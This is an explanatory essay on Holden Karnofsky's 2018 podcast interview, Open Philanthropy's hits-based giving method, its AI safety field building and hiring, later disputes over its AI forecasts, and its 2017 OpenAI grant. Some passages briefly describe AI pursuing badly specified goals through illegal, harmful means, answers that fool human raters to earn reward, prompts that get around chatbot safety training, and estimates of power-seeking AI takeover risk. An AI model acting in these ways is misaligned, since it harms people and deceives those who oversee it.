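# Holden Karnofsky's 2018 interview on hits-based giving and Open Philanthropy's early AI grants

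## The interview and the method of hits-based giving

In February 2018 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a two-and-a-half-hour interview to the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a show about careers that tackle large global problems. Wiblin and Harris (2018) timed the episode, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, to a recruitment round at the foundation. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, disclosed at the start that Good Ventures, the foundation's main source of money, was also 80,000 Hours' largest funder, but said he did not think this had changed the interview.

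In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, colleagues at a hedge fund, wanted to know which charities would help the most people for the least money. Charity raters, foundations and the charities themselves could not tell them. They left their jobs and founded GiveWell, which publishes detailed research on charities with strong evidence behind them. By 2018 donors were giving about $100 million a year on its recommendation.

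A few years after founding GiveWell, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune came from Facebook, which Moskovitz had co-founded. The couple planned to give away billions of dollars within their lifetimes, through Good Ventures, and had found as little guidance as Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had. GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs to advise them, and this project grew into Open Philanthropy. At the time of the interview, Open Philanthropy had about 20 staff, with Karnofsky as executive director and Tuna as president, and gave away between $100 million and $200 million a year. It funded work on criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness, scientific research, the risks of advanced AI and a few smaller causes. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

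Karnofsky told Wiblin that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had in some ways opposite philosophies. GiveWell wanted proven programmes and a case for them that anyone could read online, while Open Philanthropy looked for risky projects that might take decades to produce results.

### The case for funding long shots

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to justify the whole portfolio. Karnofsky set out the method in an essay, "Hits-based giving", dated 4 April 2016 on Coefficient Giving's blog. He started from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He asked readers to compare a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with another $1 million grant that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

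- Certain grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
- Long shot: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

Karnofsky counted the two as equally promising. The long shot is the better choice only if its odds rise above 10% or its payoff above 5,000, so the reasoning doesn't favour risk for its own sake. The foundation repeats the example in *Hits-Based Giving*, a rewritten version of the essay, which it published the day it was renamed Coefficient Giving. It has also turned the reasoning into a threshold, which it explains in *Cost-Effectiveness*. In global health and wellbeing, it wants each dollar to do about 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 times meets that threshold, as does a 10% chance of 30,000 times.

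Karnofsky gave comparative advantage as one reason to expect long shots to succeed with any regularity. Governments have far more money than philanthropists but must justify their spending to voters, and companies must make a profit. A philanthropist can fund work that is early, unpopular or slow, and can tolerate a string of failures, as a venture capital firm does.

The other part was history. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation paid a team of agricultural scientists, including Norman Borlaug, to breed better crops for poor countries, beginning with Mexico. The new varieties spread, India went from importing wheat to exporting it, and common estimates credit this "Green Revolution" with saving a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and women's rights activist, wrote a cheque for $40,000 to fund work on a contraceptive pill. The activist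 Margaret Sanger had proposed the idea, and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus led the research team. Karnofsky doubted that a government would have paid for either project at the time.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, and Karnofsky himself called them "cherry-picked" in the interview. He had found his pattern by reading a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, and the foundation then hired historians to check some of the more interesting ones. A collection of successes can show how large a hit may be, but not how many projects failed for each hit, which matters just as much to the expected value.

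The portfolio argument also requires more grants than people usually suggest. Karnofsky described ten grants, each with a 10% chance of a huge success, from which a funder might get nine failures and one hit. If the grants are independent, the chance of no hits is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A funder would need 22 such grants to bring that chance below 10%, and 44 to bring it below 1%. Forty grants that all depend on the same premise, such as a certain technology arriving soon, are closer to one bet than to forty because they could all fail together if the premise is wrong.

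Before any grant came the choice of cause, which Karnofsky thought might account for nearly all the difference in how much good a philanthropist does. The foundation spent about two years on it, and used three criteria:

- importance: how many individuals a plausible win would help, and by how much
- neglectedness: how little money and attention the problem already gets
- tractability: how realistic a win is within a reasonable time

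Staff listed candidate causes (for global catastrophes, these included asteroids and geomagnetic storms), talked to a couple of experts and read a couple of papers on each, and scored the results in spreadsheets. They then looked more closely at those that stood out and tried to hire someone to lead the work. Whether they found the right person largely determined what happened next.

The foundation compared each proposed grant, within and between causes, with "the last dollar" it would otherwise spend. Expected value did not give a usable answer when the comparison depended on how much animals matter relative to people. In the *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), a public conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill later that year, Karnofsky explained that if a chicken's experience counts for 1% of a human's, all the money should go to farm animals, and if it counts for 0.001%, all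 of it should go to people. Nobody knows the right figure, so the foundation planned to divide its money into separate pots, each with its own moral assumptions, and to maximise expected value within each pot. Karnofsky said plainly that the size of each pot was a matter of judgement. In practice, the foundation maximises expected value only after it has made its largest decisions on other grounds.

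### The rules the essay sets aside

Most of the essay discusses principles that Karnofsky thought were sound elsewhere but wrong for this kind of giving. He tested a principle by asking whether it would have ruled out something like the Green Revolution.

Karnofsky would not require strong evidence before funding a project. Good evidence takes sustained, well-funded work, so an idea that already has it has usually found other backers. He also would not defer to expert consensus, since neglected ideas are often ones that most experts dismiss. But he considered it a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with the foundation. In the interview, he added that it is a bad time to be contrarian when every expert disagrees with you and knows more than you do.

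The foundation also dropped full written justification. Karnofsky feared that staff who had to defend every grant in public would come to favour grants that were easy to defend. Staff therefore argued for a grant in an internal document, which other staff later adapted for publication.

Karnofsky's position on conflicts of interest is the most uncomfortable part of the method. He declined to put "extremely high weight" on avoiding them, using himself as an example. He had friends, some of them housemates, who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Barring them from advising him or seeking funding would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If a handful of projects produce most of the good, losing even a few ideas that way could mean losing much of that good. As safeguards, he proposed disclosing the ties to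 those who decide, looking hard for opposing views, and getting input from staff who have no such ties. This reasoning bears directly on the foundation's 2017 grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI.

Each of these departures has a decent argument behind it, but a funder that makes all of them at once is asking outsiders to trust its staff's judgement. Evidence, expert agreement, a full public case and distance from the recipient are the main things an outsider could use to check a grant, and the funder has relaxed all four. Karnofsky conceded that the foundation would often look overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk it would be both. He answered that a funder can bet on unpopular ideas without arrogance if it is open about its doubts, works hard to learn the case against its own view, and keeps to ordinary ethics.

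The foundation has since tightened parts of this approach. In the 2025 version, Coefficient Giving still does not require strong evidence or consensus, but says it turns down a project if it cannot tell what success would look like. It also puts more weight on a grantee's track record. The 2025 version no longer includes the passage about conflicts of interest.

### How a grant won approval

A program officer, the staff member who leads a foundation's work on one cause and proposes its grants, made most of the decisions. Karnofsky wanted few people to be able to veto a grant because, he argued in the essay, a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but is rarely extraordinary. He applied the same thinking to recipients, and preferred to give strong leaders money with few or no conditions.

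The officer first wrote an internal case for the grant. According to Karnofsky in Wiblin and Harris, the officer had to answer set questions in it: what was special about the grant, how and when the foundation would know whether it was working, what reservations the officer had, and what the best case against the grant was. The officer also had to include predictions with probabilities. Karnofsky and Tuna then reviewed the document. Once they approved, other staff settled the terms and paid the money.

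How far did the two approvers have to agree? Open Philanthropy's guideline, the 50/40/10 rule, divided each officer's portfolio by dollars.

- At least 50% had to be "good": the case had convinced Karnofsky and Tuna, to the point where they could defend the grant themselves.
- Another 40% could be merely "okay". They saw where the officer was coming from, and could imagine being persuaded if they knew more, but did not fully buy it.
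- The last 10% was discretionary. The officer sent a very short email, and unless the approvers saw a major red flag or a risk of harm, silence for 24 hours meant yes.

For an officer with $20 million to give, that is $10 million for grants the approvers believed in, $8 million for grants they could accept and $2 million for grants they might know almost nothing about. The second half was held to a looser standard because an officer may be right about a grant but unable to put the reasons on paper. Much of the useful information in a field is about who is good at their job, and people share it only with those they trust.

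This dependence on personal networks is also a weakness, because nearly everyone who advises a program officer has money from the foundation or hopes to get some. Karnofsky repeated a joke that once you become a philanthropist, you never again tell a bad joke, because everybody laughs. He thought an officer people wouldn't tell the truth to was one of the worst hires a foundation could make, and admitted that he had no good solution to the problem.

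### When failure does harm

In the two-grant example a failed project costs $1 million and nothing else. Many real projects can leave the world worse off. A clumsy campaign can discredit its cause, and a new technology can have victims. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the long shot keeps its 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths but also has a 5% chance of causing 6,000, with nothing happening in the remaining 85% of cases:

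(0.10 × 5,000) − (0.05 × 6,000) = 500 − 300 = 200

The grant that had looked as good as the certain one is now worth less than half as much. Its expected value reaches zero when the chance of harm is 500 ÷ 6,000, about 8.3%, and above that it is worse than making no grant. Overestimating the odds of success makes things worse. If the true chance of the good outcome is 5% and not 10%, the expected value is 250 − 300 = −50, so the grant does harm on average. This is a realistic worry, because Coefficient Giving now says it suspects its own models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and that failed bets can have real downsides.

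Karnofsky does address this in the essay. He advises funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to let the worst case determine how cautiously they proceed and how much work they put into counterarguments. The discretionary tenth of the 50/40/10 rule follows the same idea, since the officer doesn't have to prove the upside but the approvers can still stop a grant over its downside.

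Still, the advice is less precise than the arithmetic. Imagining a worst case does not tell a funder how likely it is, and the decision in the example depends on whether that likelihood is 3% or 10%. The 2025 version adds that the worst case should be "acceptable", which is a different rule. With a 1% chance of causing 6,000 deaths, the illustrative grant still has an expected value of 440, yet many people would call that worst case unacceptable and refuse the grant. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority when they conflict. Having few decision-makers helps a strange good idea get through, but it also leaves fewer people to notice that a strange idea is dangerous.

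The historical cases offer little help here, because Karnofsky chose them for the size of their effects and noted in the essay that he was setting aside whether those effects were good. One was the decades-long funding of the conservative legal movement in the United States. He told Wiblin that some people think the result is amazing and others think it is terrible.

### Has anyone measured the hit rate?

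Later in 2016 Peter Wildeford, who then published as Peter Hurford, proposed testing the method against past results in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford, 2016). Wildeford found the approach plausible but worried that without good selection it would amount to random giving, and that the famous successes might be the few that worked out of a much larger number of attempts. One suggested test was to add up the value of the biggest hits from the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and divide it by everything those foundations had spent. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, Wildeford would be pretty convinced.

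Wildeford offered $1,500 for a satisfactory answer, and by March 2017 a volunteer had taken the job. By then the plan had grown to scoring twenty large funders of foreign aid, both foundations and government agencies, on a scale from evidence-backed to hits-based, and ranking 40 of their grants without knowing who had made them. The fee rose to $2,000. In August 2017 Wildeford reported that the project was not feasible in that form because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

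Open Philanthropy had its own records, so it was much better placed to count, but it moved away from doing so. Ten days after the interview came out, Davis (2018) announced on Open Philanthropy's blog, in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, that the foundation would not carry out or publish the detailed grant-by-grant reviews it had once planned. If a grant had only ever had a small chance of working, its failure taught the staff little. Instead, they would hold an informal call about every six months and publish when a result was unusually clear.

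The argument is sound for a single grant but not for a few hundred. One failure is unsurprising at 10% odds of success, but 300 in a row would mean that the odds were wrong. The foundation saw the need to review its grants together. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reported internal reviews of the criminal justice and farm animal portfolios and the start of an "impact evaluation" team that could check such reviews with some independence. In 2019 the foundation made 311 grants, but *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reported only one major case study, which was internal, and no robust, repeatable process yet. *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* described the work as "temporarily deprioritized" after staff changes and a turn towards finding new causes, and Karnofsky expected no significant progress in the coming year.

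The foundation later checked some of its results. Karnofsky and Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that an internal review had found returns well above the foundation's bar from grants for housing and land-use reform, and that they had commissioned an outside review of the analysis. In 2025 the foundation listed some hits and misses. The hits include its support, from 2017, for the protein-design laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The misses so far include gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. In 2018 Karnofsky had put that grant at something like $20 million and said that every day gained might prevent a thousand deaths.

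None of this amounts to a hit rate, and no one appears to have published one. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, who now runs the foundation, admits to having struggled for years to "crisply articulate our track record", then lists its biggest wins. The first is more than 100,000 lives saved through evidence-backed global health programmes, but that is the kind of giving GiveWell does, so it doesn't test the hits-based approach. The list also omits failures and total spending, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. GiveWell has begun to publish reviews of its grants two to three years after making them. In *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), it also acknowledged an error in its impact estimates, found within two weeks of publication, and corrected them.

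In the foundation's defence, the share of grants that succeed matters less than what the successes are worth, and a high share might only mean that the staff were playing safe. Karnofsky also told Wiblin to expect results after five to twenty years. But the grants of 2016 and 2017 are now well inside that window, and Wildeford's ratio of total value to total spending would avoid the problem with measuring the share that succeed. Until someone makes even a rough estimate of that ratio, the case for hits-based giving rests on the arithmetic and on chosen examples.

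Asked in 2018 what had worked so far, Karnofsky cited one of those examples, the wave of American companies promising to stop buying eggs from caged hens, as "sort of an early hit." Davis put it at over 200 companies and about 225 million hens, for $3 million in grants. Coefficient Giving now claims over 2,700 companies worldwide and more than 250 million birds a year. The scale has held up, at least by the foundation's own count, but what would have happened without the grants remains just as uncertain. Davis allowed that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before the foundation's money.

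## Building a field of AI safety research and hiring for it

Grants on the risks of advanced AI could not produce an early hit like the cage-free pledges, because the technology did not exist yet. Karnofsky said in Wiblin and Harris that he would be happy for now to see more people doing AI safety research than before, especially with the foundation's funding.

### A one-in-ten chance of transformative AI

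Karnofsky worried about transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they can develop new technology, and that a computer could in principle do the same kind of thinking faster. An AI that could read the scientific literature, propose experiments and greatly speed up research might be transformative even if it didn't match people at everything. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2038 at 10% or more.

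Those odds suited a foundation that already accepted long shots, but the grants also have to change what happens. Suppose, for illustration, that they would prevent a disaster in one of every hundred cases where transformative AI arrives by 2038. The chance that they matter in that period is then 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Karnofsky's own example of a long shot had a 10% chance of success, a hundred times higher. The case for the AI grants therefore depends heavily on the size of the stakes, and Karnofsky thought a success in this area could rival the Green Revolution.

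He saw two ways the technology could go badly. One was misuse by whoever gained power from it. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, had gone from beating no professionals to easily beating all of them within months. A similar jump in scientific ability could put a couple of countries far ahead of the rest, as at the start of the Cold War, and one of them might use its lead to do terrible things.

The other danger was accidents, in which an AI pursues a goal its designers specified badly. AI systems in 2018 learned best from goals that a programmer could score exactly. "Maximise the money in this bank account" is such a goal, and a capable AI might find clever, illegal and harmful ways to achieve it. "Stop other AIs from mucking things up" is closer to what people might want, but nobody knows how to turn it into a score.

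### The 2012 criticism

Six years earlier, Karnofsky had taken a very different view. His essay "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" advised against supporting the Singularity Institute, a small group that warned of powerful AI with destructive goals and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He told Wiblin that he had always accepted that a very intelligent machine could have terrible values, but had doubted that it would be hard to give it good ones. He had also found nobody who both knew AI systems deeply and endorsed the institute's concerns, and he had assumed that a good counterargument existed.

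By 2018, Karnofsky had come to think that a lack of interest among AI researchers was weak evidence that there was nothing to worry about, because building today's AI systems is a different job from working out what future systems might do. He didn't go as far as calling this a complete reversal, and he still disagreed with MIRI on some specifics. But he gave MIRI a lot of credit for being early to the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

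The correction is reasonable, but it weakens a useful check, since anyone with an odd belief can explain why experts ignore it. When Wiblin raised this, Karnofsky agreed that such an explanation is never enough by itself. He wanted a specific account of what each kind of institution does well and badly. Universities, he said, reward new insights and neglect pulling existing knowledge together. His example was David Roodman, who had reviewed the research on imprisonment and crime for the foundation and found fatal flaws in about half of the best studies. Several journals rejected the paper, and Karnofsky blamed its lack of a new method or insight. For the same reason, he expected universities to neglect the question of when transformative AI will arrive.

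### Paying for people before anyone knows the problem

Field building means funding people, posts, fellowships and events so that a subject becomes an established area of research. Karnofsky chose it because nobody could plan in detail for a technology that might be 20 years away, but experts who had spent their careers on what could go wrong would be useful whatever form it took. He imagined hundreds or thousands of such experts, in place of the "very small fringe" community of 2018.

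A neglected subject tends to stay neglected because professors already have their specialities and students rarely enter a field that has no professors. A funder can change this by paying for professors, students and conferences together. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation, had found that philanthropists did this for fields such as geriatrics. In AI, the foundation was funding professors and choosing its first student fellows. It also supported MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Karnofsky reported that the largest AI grant of 2018 was five years of funding to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy center at Georgetown University.

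Uncertainty about the effects of AI regulation shows why the foundation preferred to fund expertise over particular solutions. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, staff asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and could not rule out that it would raise the risk by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards.

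Field building can also backfire. Muehlhauser's study suggested that early promoters of nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) attracted hype and media coverage without building strong ties to scientists. Karnofsky concluded that they made parts of these subjects taboo in universities, including work that could have had a decent scientific basis. Scientists decide who gets tenure, so he did not want to set the press against them. He called this "the mistake we really don't wanna make" with AI safety.

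He hoped that more top AI researchers would take up two problems. One was reward learning, which tries to teach an AI goals that people can recognise but not define. OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI laboratories, had trained an AI to do a backflip by having people judge examples of its behaviour, without anyone defining a backflip in code. The same idea became standard in making chatbots. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by having people rank its answers, building a model of their preferences, and rewarding the chatbot for answers that the model scored highly.

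Karnofsky picked an important line of research, but its success may have sped up the AI development that he wanted the world to prepare for. Reward learning made chatbots better at doing what people ask, which helped turn them into popular products. It also does not remove the risk of accidents, because an answer that fools the person rating it earns as much reward as a correct one.

The other problem was adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make an AI fail. An image can look exactly like a dog to a person while an AI classifies it as an ostrich with complete confidence. Karnofsky worried that a far more capable system could fail in this way when given unfamiliar inputs. Chatbots have a similar weakness, and users still find prompts that get around their safety training.

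AI safety is now a recognised career. The leading AI companies employ teams to work on it, and several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. It is hard to tell how much of this the foundation caused, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have drawn people and money to the subject anyway. The foundation's spending on technical safety research did not rise steadily. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the forum user 22tom (2024) spent a few hours in its grant database and counted $28 million for 2024 up to late October, down from a peak in 2022. About 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. That left about $9 million for everything else, about 80% less than in 2022.

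### The 2018 recruitment round

Karnofsky thought job interviews were "incredibly unreliable". He preferred work trials, in which a candidate does a task of some real value to the foundation and both sides learn what working together is like. He wanted program officers who could set out their arguments systematically and whom others in the field respected enough to confide in. He also wanted breadth, because someone who had spent years promoting veganism might keep funding that out of habit and overlook campaigns aimed at companies.

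In 2018 the foundation expected to add three to six generalist research analysts to its staff of about 20. They would compare causes, review evidence and investigate grants. It also advertised for three AI specialists:

- **Technical research:** someone to understand every line of AI safety work and judge its strengths and weaknesses, which researchers busy with their own projects had no time to do.
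- **Policy and strategy:** someone to work out what might happen if AI suddenly sped up technological development in some countries and not others, and what agreements could help.
- **Forecasting:** someone to become the world expert on when AI will be able to do what.

As far as Karnofsky knew, nobody had made AI forecasting their life's work. The best available evidence came from surveys of AI researchers, who work on current systems and have little reason to ask, for example, how much computing power would match a human brain. He wanted the forecaster to give calibrated probabilities, so that things called 80% likely would happen about 80% of the time, and did not expect a specific date. If no specialist was ready, a generalist might learn the job. Karnofsky (2018), in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, told potential applicants that new analysts would try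 several kinds of work before the foundation decided what each did best.

A year later, Muehlhauser described the analyst search in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. The process consisted of a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the foundation's aims. The foundation invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, and hired a fifth applicant without a trial because their work tests were so good.

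Five hires was within Karnofsky's range, but the trial took 36 months of work (twelve people for three months each), or nine months for each person hired from it. Staff usually could not tell whether someone suited the job until about two months in. Much of the work was new to the foundation, so it had no finished examples to show people and struggled to explain what good work looked like. Participants told the foundation that the trial was more stressful than it had realised, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that it had not been clear how staff would judge them. Some tests were frustrating and revealed little. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people the foundation turned down could have excelled there. The foundation decided against another trial on that scale.

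The results also show how much the foundation relied on people it already knew. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none came from contacting strangers. Muehlhauser admitted that one test may have unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas. This is a problem for a funder whose main safeguard against overconfidence was seeking out opposing views.

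In his review of 2018, Karnofsky reported the five research hires but did not mention the three AI posts. He also announced a new project, "worldview investigations", to examine debatable beliefs behind the foundation's choice of causes. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036. Over the next few years, staff published long reports on when such AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

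### Yudkowsky's challenge

Those reports became the main evidence in an attack by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, December 2025), he charged that the foundation had expected AI too late and rated the danger too low. He believed these views had controlled its funding and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He invited insiders to prove him wrong, asking whether anyone who expected human-level AI in under 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over the foundation's money or publicity before ChatGPT.

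His example on timing was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology called "biological anchors". One anchor was the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another was all the computation performed over the course of evolution. In related work, Joe Carlsmith, who according to Open Philanthropy joined as a research analyst in September 2018, concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

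Cotra then assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would let developers afford more computation. Transformative AI becomes possible when the affordable amount reaches the required amount, and Cotra's median date for that was 2050. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes starting estimates of the 2020 requirement of about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor and 10³⁸ for one of the neural-network anchors, a ten-billion-fold difference.

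Because the range is so wide, the date depends mostly on which anchors one believes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", adjusted the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose a date by intuition and then find numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. These claims can both be true, but neither makes 2050 a solid estimate.

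Yudkowsky criticized a report in which Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He called this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", the mistake of splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a small number. Six steps at 60% each give just under 5%, while six at 80% give 26%, so a little too much doubt at every step greatly lowers the estimate. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT.

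Several people who had been close to the foundation replied. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed that around 2020 the foundation's view was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin, but doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical research. The researcher argued that funders prefer to plan for early and dangerous AI because they can most easily influence those cases. Another participant cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said he would not give AI such high priority if he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 below 10%. This participant believed the foundation had aimed most of its AI safety money at earlier and riskier scenarios than Yudkowsky described.

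Yudkowsky had also criticised "Oxford EA", the effective altruists based in Oxford. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, answered that in a 2017 exercise eight people, many of them well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, had each given a median date for human-level AI. The dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. MacAskill admitted he had been wrong about timing, but recalled that close advisers to the foundation's staff had expected AI in 10 to 20 years. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky overstated the case but had the direction right, and saw the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky replied that there are "higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error".

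The replies are more convincing about funding. The foundation made AI a priority because transformative AI might come soon, and Karnofsky had said so in 2016. There is less evidence about danger for the early years. But by August 2022 Karnofsky, who still helped run the foundation, had written that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were below 10% or above 90%.

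Yudkowsky's case is stronger on publicity. In the LessWrong discussion, also titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he pointed out that when the foundation ran a contest to change its views on AI, it gave all the prize money to entries arguing that advanced AI would arrive later or pose less risk. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people the foundation treated as senior advisers. The speakers took the possibility of early arrival seriously but kept quiet because they feared that publicity would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. Their reasoning resembles the lesson Karnofsky drew from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky saw this restraint as part of the harm. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger calmly giving a 10% chance that the ship would sink while others shouted for the lifeboats.

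### The forecast in late 2026

More than 11 years remain in Karnofsky's 20-year window. AI systems have already solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI laboratories. These advances are close to his example of an AI that speeds up science, and they make 10% look too low. But AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, noted that Cotra's definition required AI capable of raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, enough to double the economy in about four years. Barnett's own median estimate for that was around 2045.

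No single outcome can show that a 10% forecast was right. If transformative AI arrives by 2038, Karnofsky's forecast will score better than one of 1% and worse than one of 50%. It is fairer to compare the foundation's forecasts with others made at the time. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that Cotra's 2020 report predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million and did not expect a $300 million run until 2050.

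## The 2017 OpenAI grant and the reasons given for it

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made by far its largest AI grant up to then, to OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. According to the grant page (Open Philanthropy, 2017), OpenAI would receive $30 million over three years, at $10 million a year, as general support that it could spend as it chose. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, jointly with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

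OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this proposal. The foundation's staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI laboratories, safety organisations and their own technical advisers. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research wherever there was promising work to do, for close study of the policy problems AI might bring, and for high-quality basic research.

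### Why the foundation wanted a seat

In its published argument for the grant, the foundation said its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, which it considered at least 10% likely. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky told Wiblin that governments and others would probably treat the leading laboratories as the experts. The foundation therefore wanted to get close to any industry organisation that was openly aiming for transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted these criteria best.

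Laboratories also mattered for careers. In Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell NYC Research Event May 22, 2017* (2017), the transcript of a talk and audience Q&A, Karnofsky said that industry had the good jobs in AI and perhaps half or more of the exciting work. Fellowships and professorships could make safety respectable in universities but would do little for a researcher who hoped to work at a famous laboratory. If such a laboratory took safety seriously, others might see safety as a possible career.

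But a foundation could not pay DeepMind or Google Brain, which both belonged to Google, to work on safety. OpenAI was "basically an industry non-profit", as Karnofsky put it in New York, so it could take a grant. This difference explains why the argument led to OpenAI and not to DeepMind, though the foundation did not state it explicitly on the grant page.

The partnership therefore mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also hoped to learn about the field and get to know top researchers. As in its field building, it preferred to be in a good position to react rather than back one line of research.

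The weak point in the 2017 case for the grant was the inference that access to OpenAI would give the foundation influence over it. A board member can speak and vote, but the other directors can ignore or outvote them. The foundation relied on goodwill, and described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with it. Yet the two had disagreed when OpenAI launched, because OpenAI stressed distributing AI broadly, while the foundation thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to the foundation's view, and the foundation was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It still expected the two sides to start from different assumptions, but counted this in the grant's favour because it would make for productive discussion. The foundation thus treated both shared values and different assumptions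 as reasons to make the grant, and it is hard to see what about OpenAI's outlook would have counted against it.

### Whether the money itself would help

The foundation also expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own". It gave no separate argument for this claim, which was open to serious doubt. The foundation itself said that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI research. OpenAI had asked about money for safety, but it could spend general support on making AI more powerful.

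A lot depends on whether the money did good or harm. Call the chance that the partnership works *p*, the benefit if it does *B*, and the effect of the money itself *M*. The grant's expected value is then:

*p* × *B* + *M*

If *M* is positive, as the foundation believed, the grant does some good even if Karnofsky changes nothing at OpenAI. If *M* is negative because the money speeds up a dangerous technology, the partnership has to make up for the harm. For example, if the money does a tenth as much harm as a successful partnership would do good, the partnership needs a better than 10% chance of success for the grant to do any good on average, and a higher chance for it to beat other uses of $30 million.

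In Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), an audience member asked whether OpenAI could contribute directly to a bad outcome. The questioner said that many people at OpenAI cared about the risks, but that their work looked more like general AI than the narrow applications one might see at Google. Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing" and did not claim to have no concerns. He said the aim was less to speed OpenAI up than to help shape it.

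He also thought it was misleading to describe safety research as in a race with research that makes AI more capable. He argued that safety research becomes more tractable as researchers get closer to powerful AI, so ten years of pure safety work before any advance in capabilities might achieve little. In his view, much of the value of starting early came from building the field.

The point about tractability is reasonable, since it is hard to test safety methods on systems that do not exist. But the field of safety research also takes years to build, and faster progress in AI leaves less time to build it. Karnofsky's answer supports doing safety research alongside capabilities research, but does not show that paying for more capabilities research is harmless.

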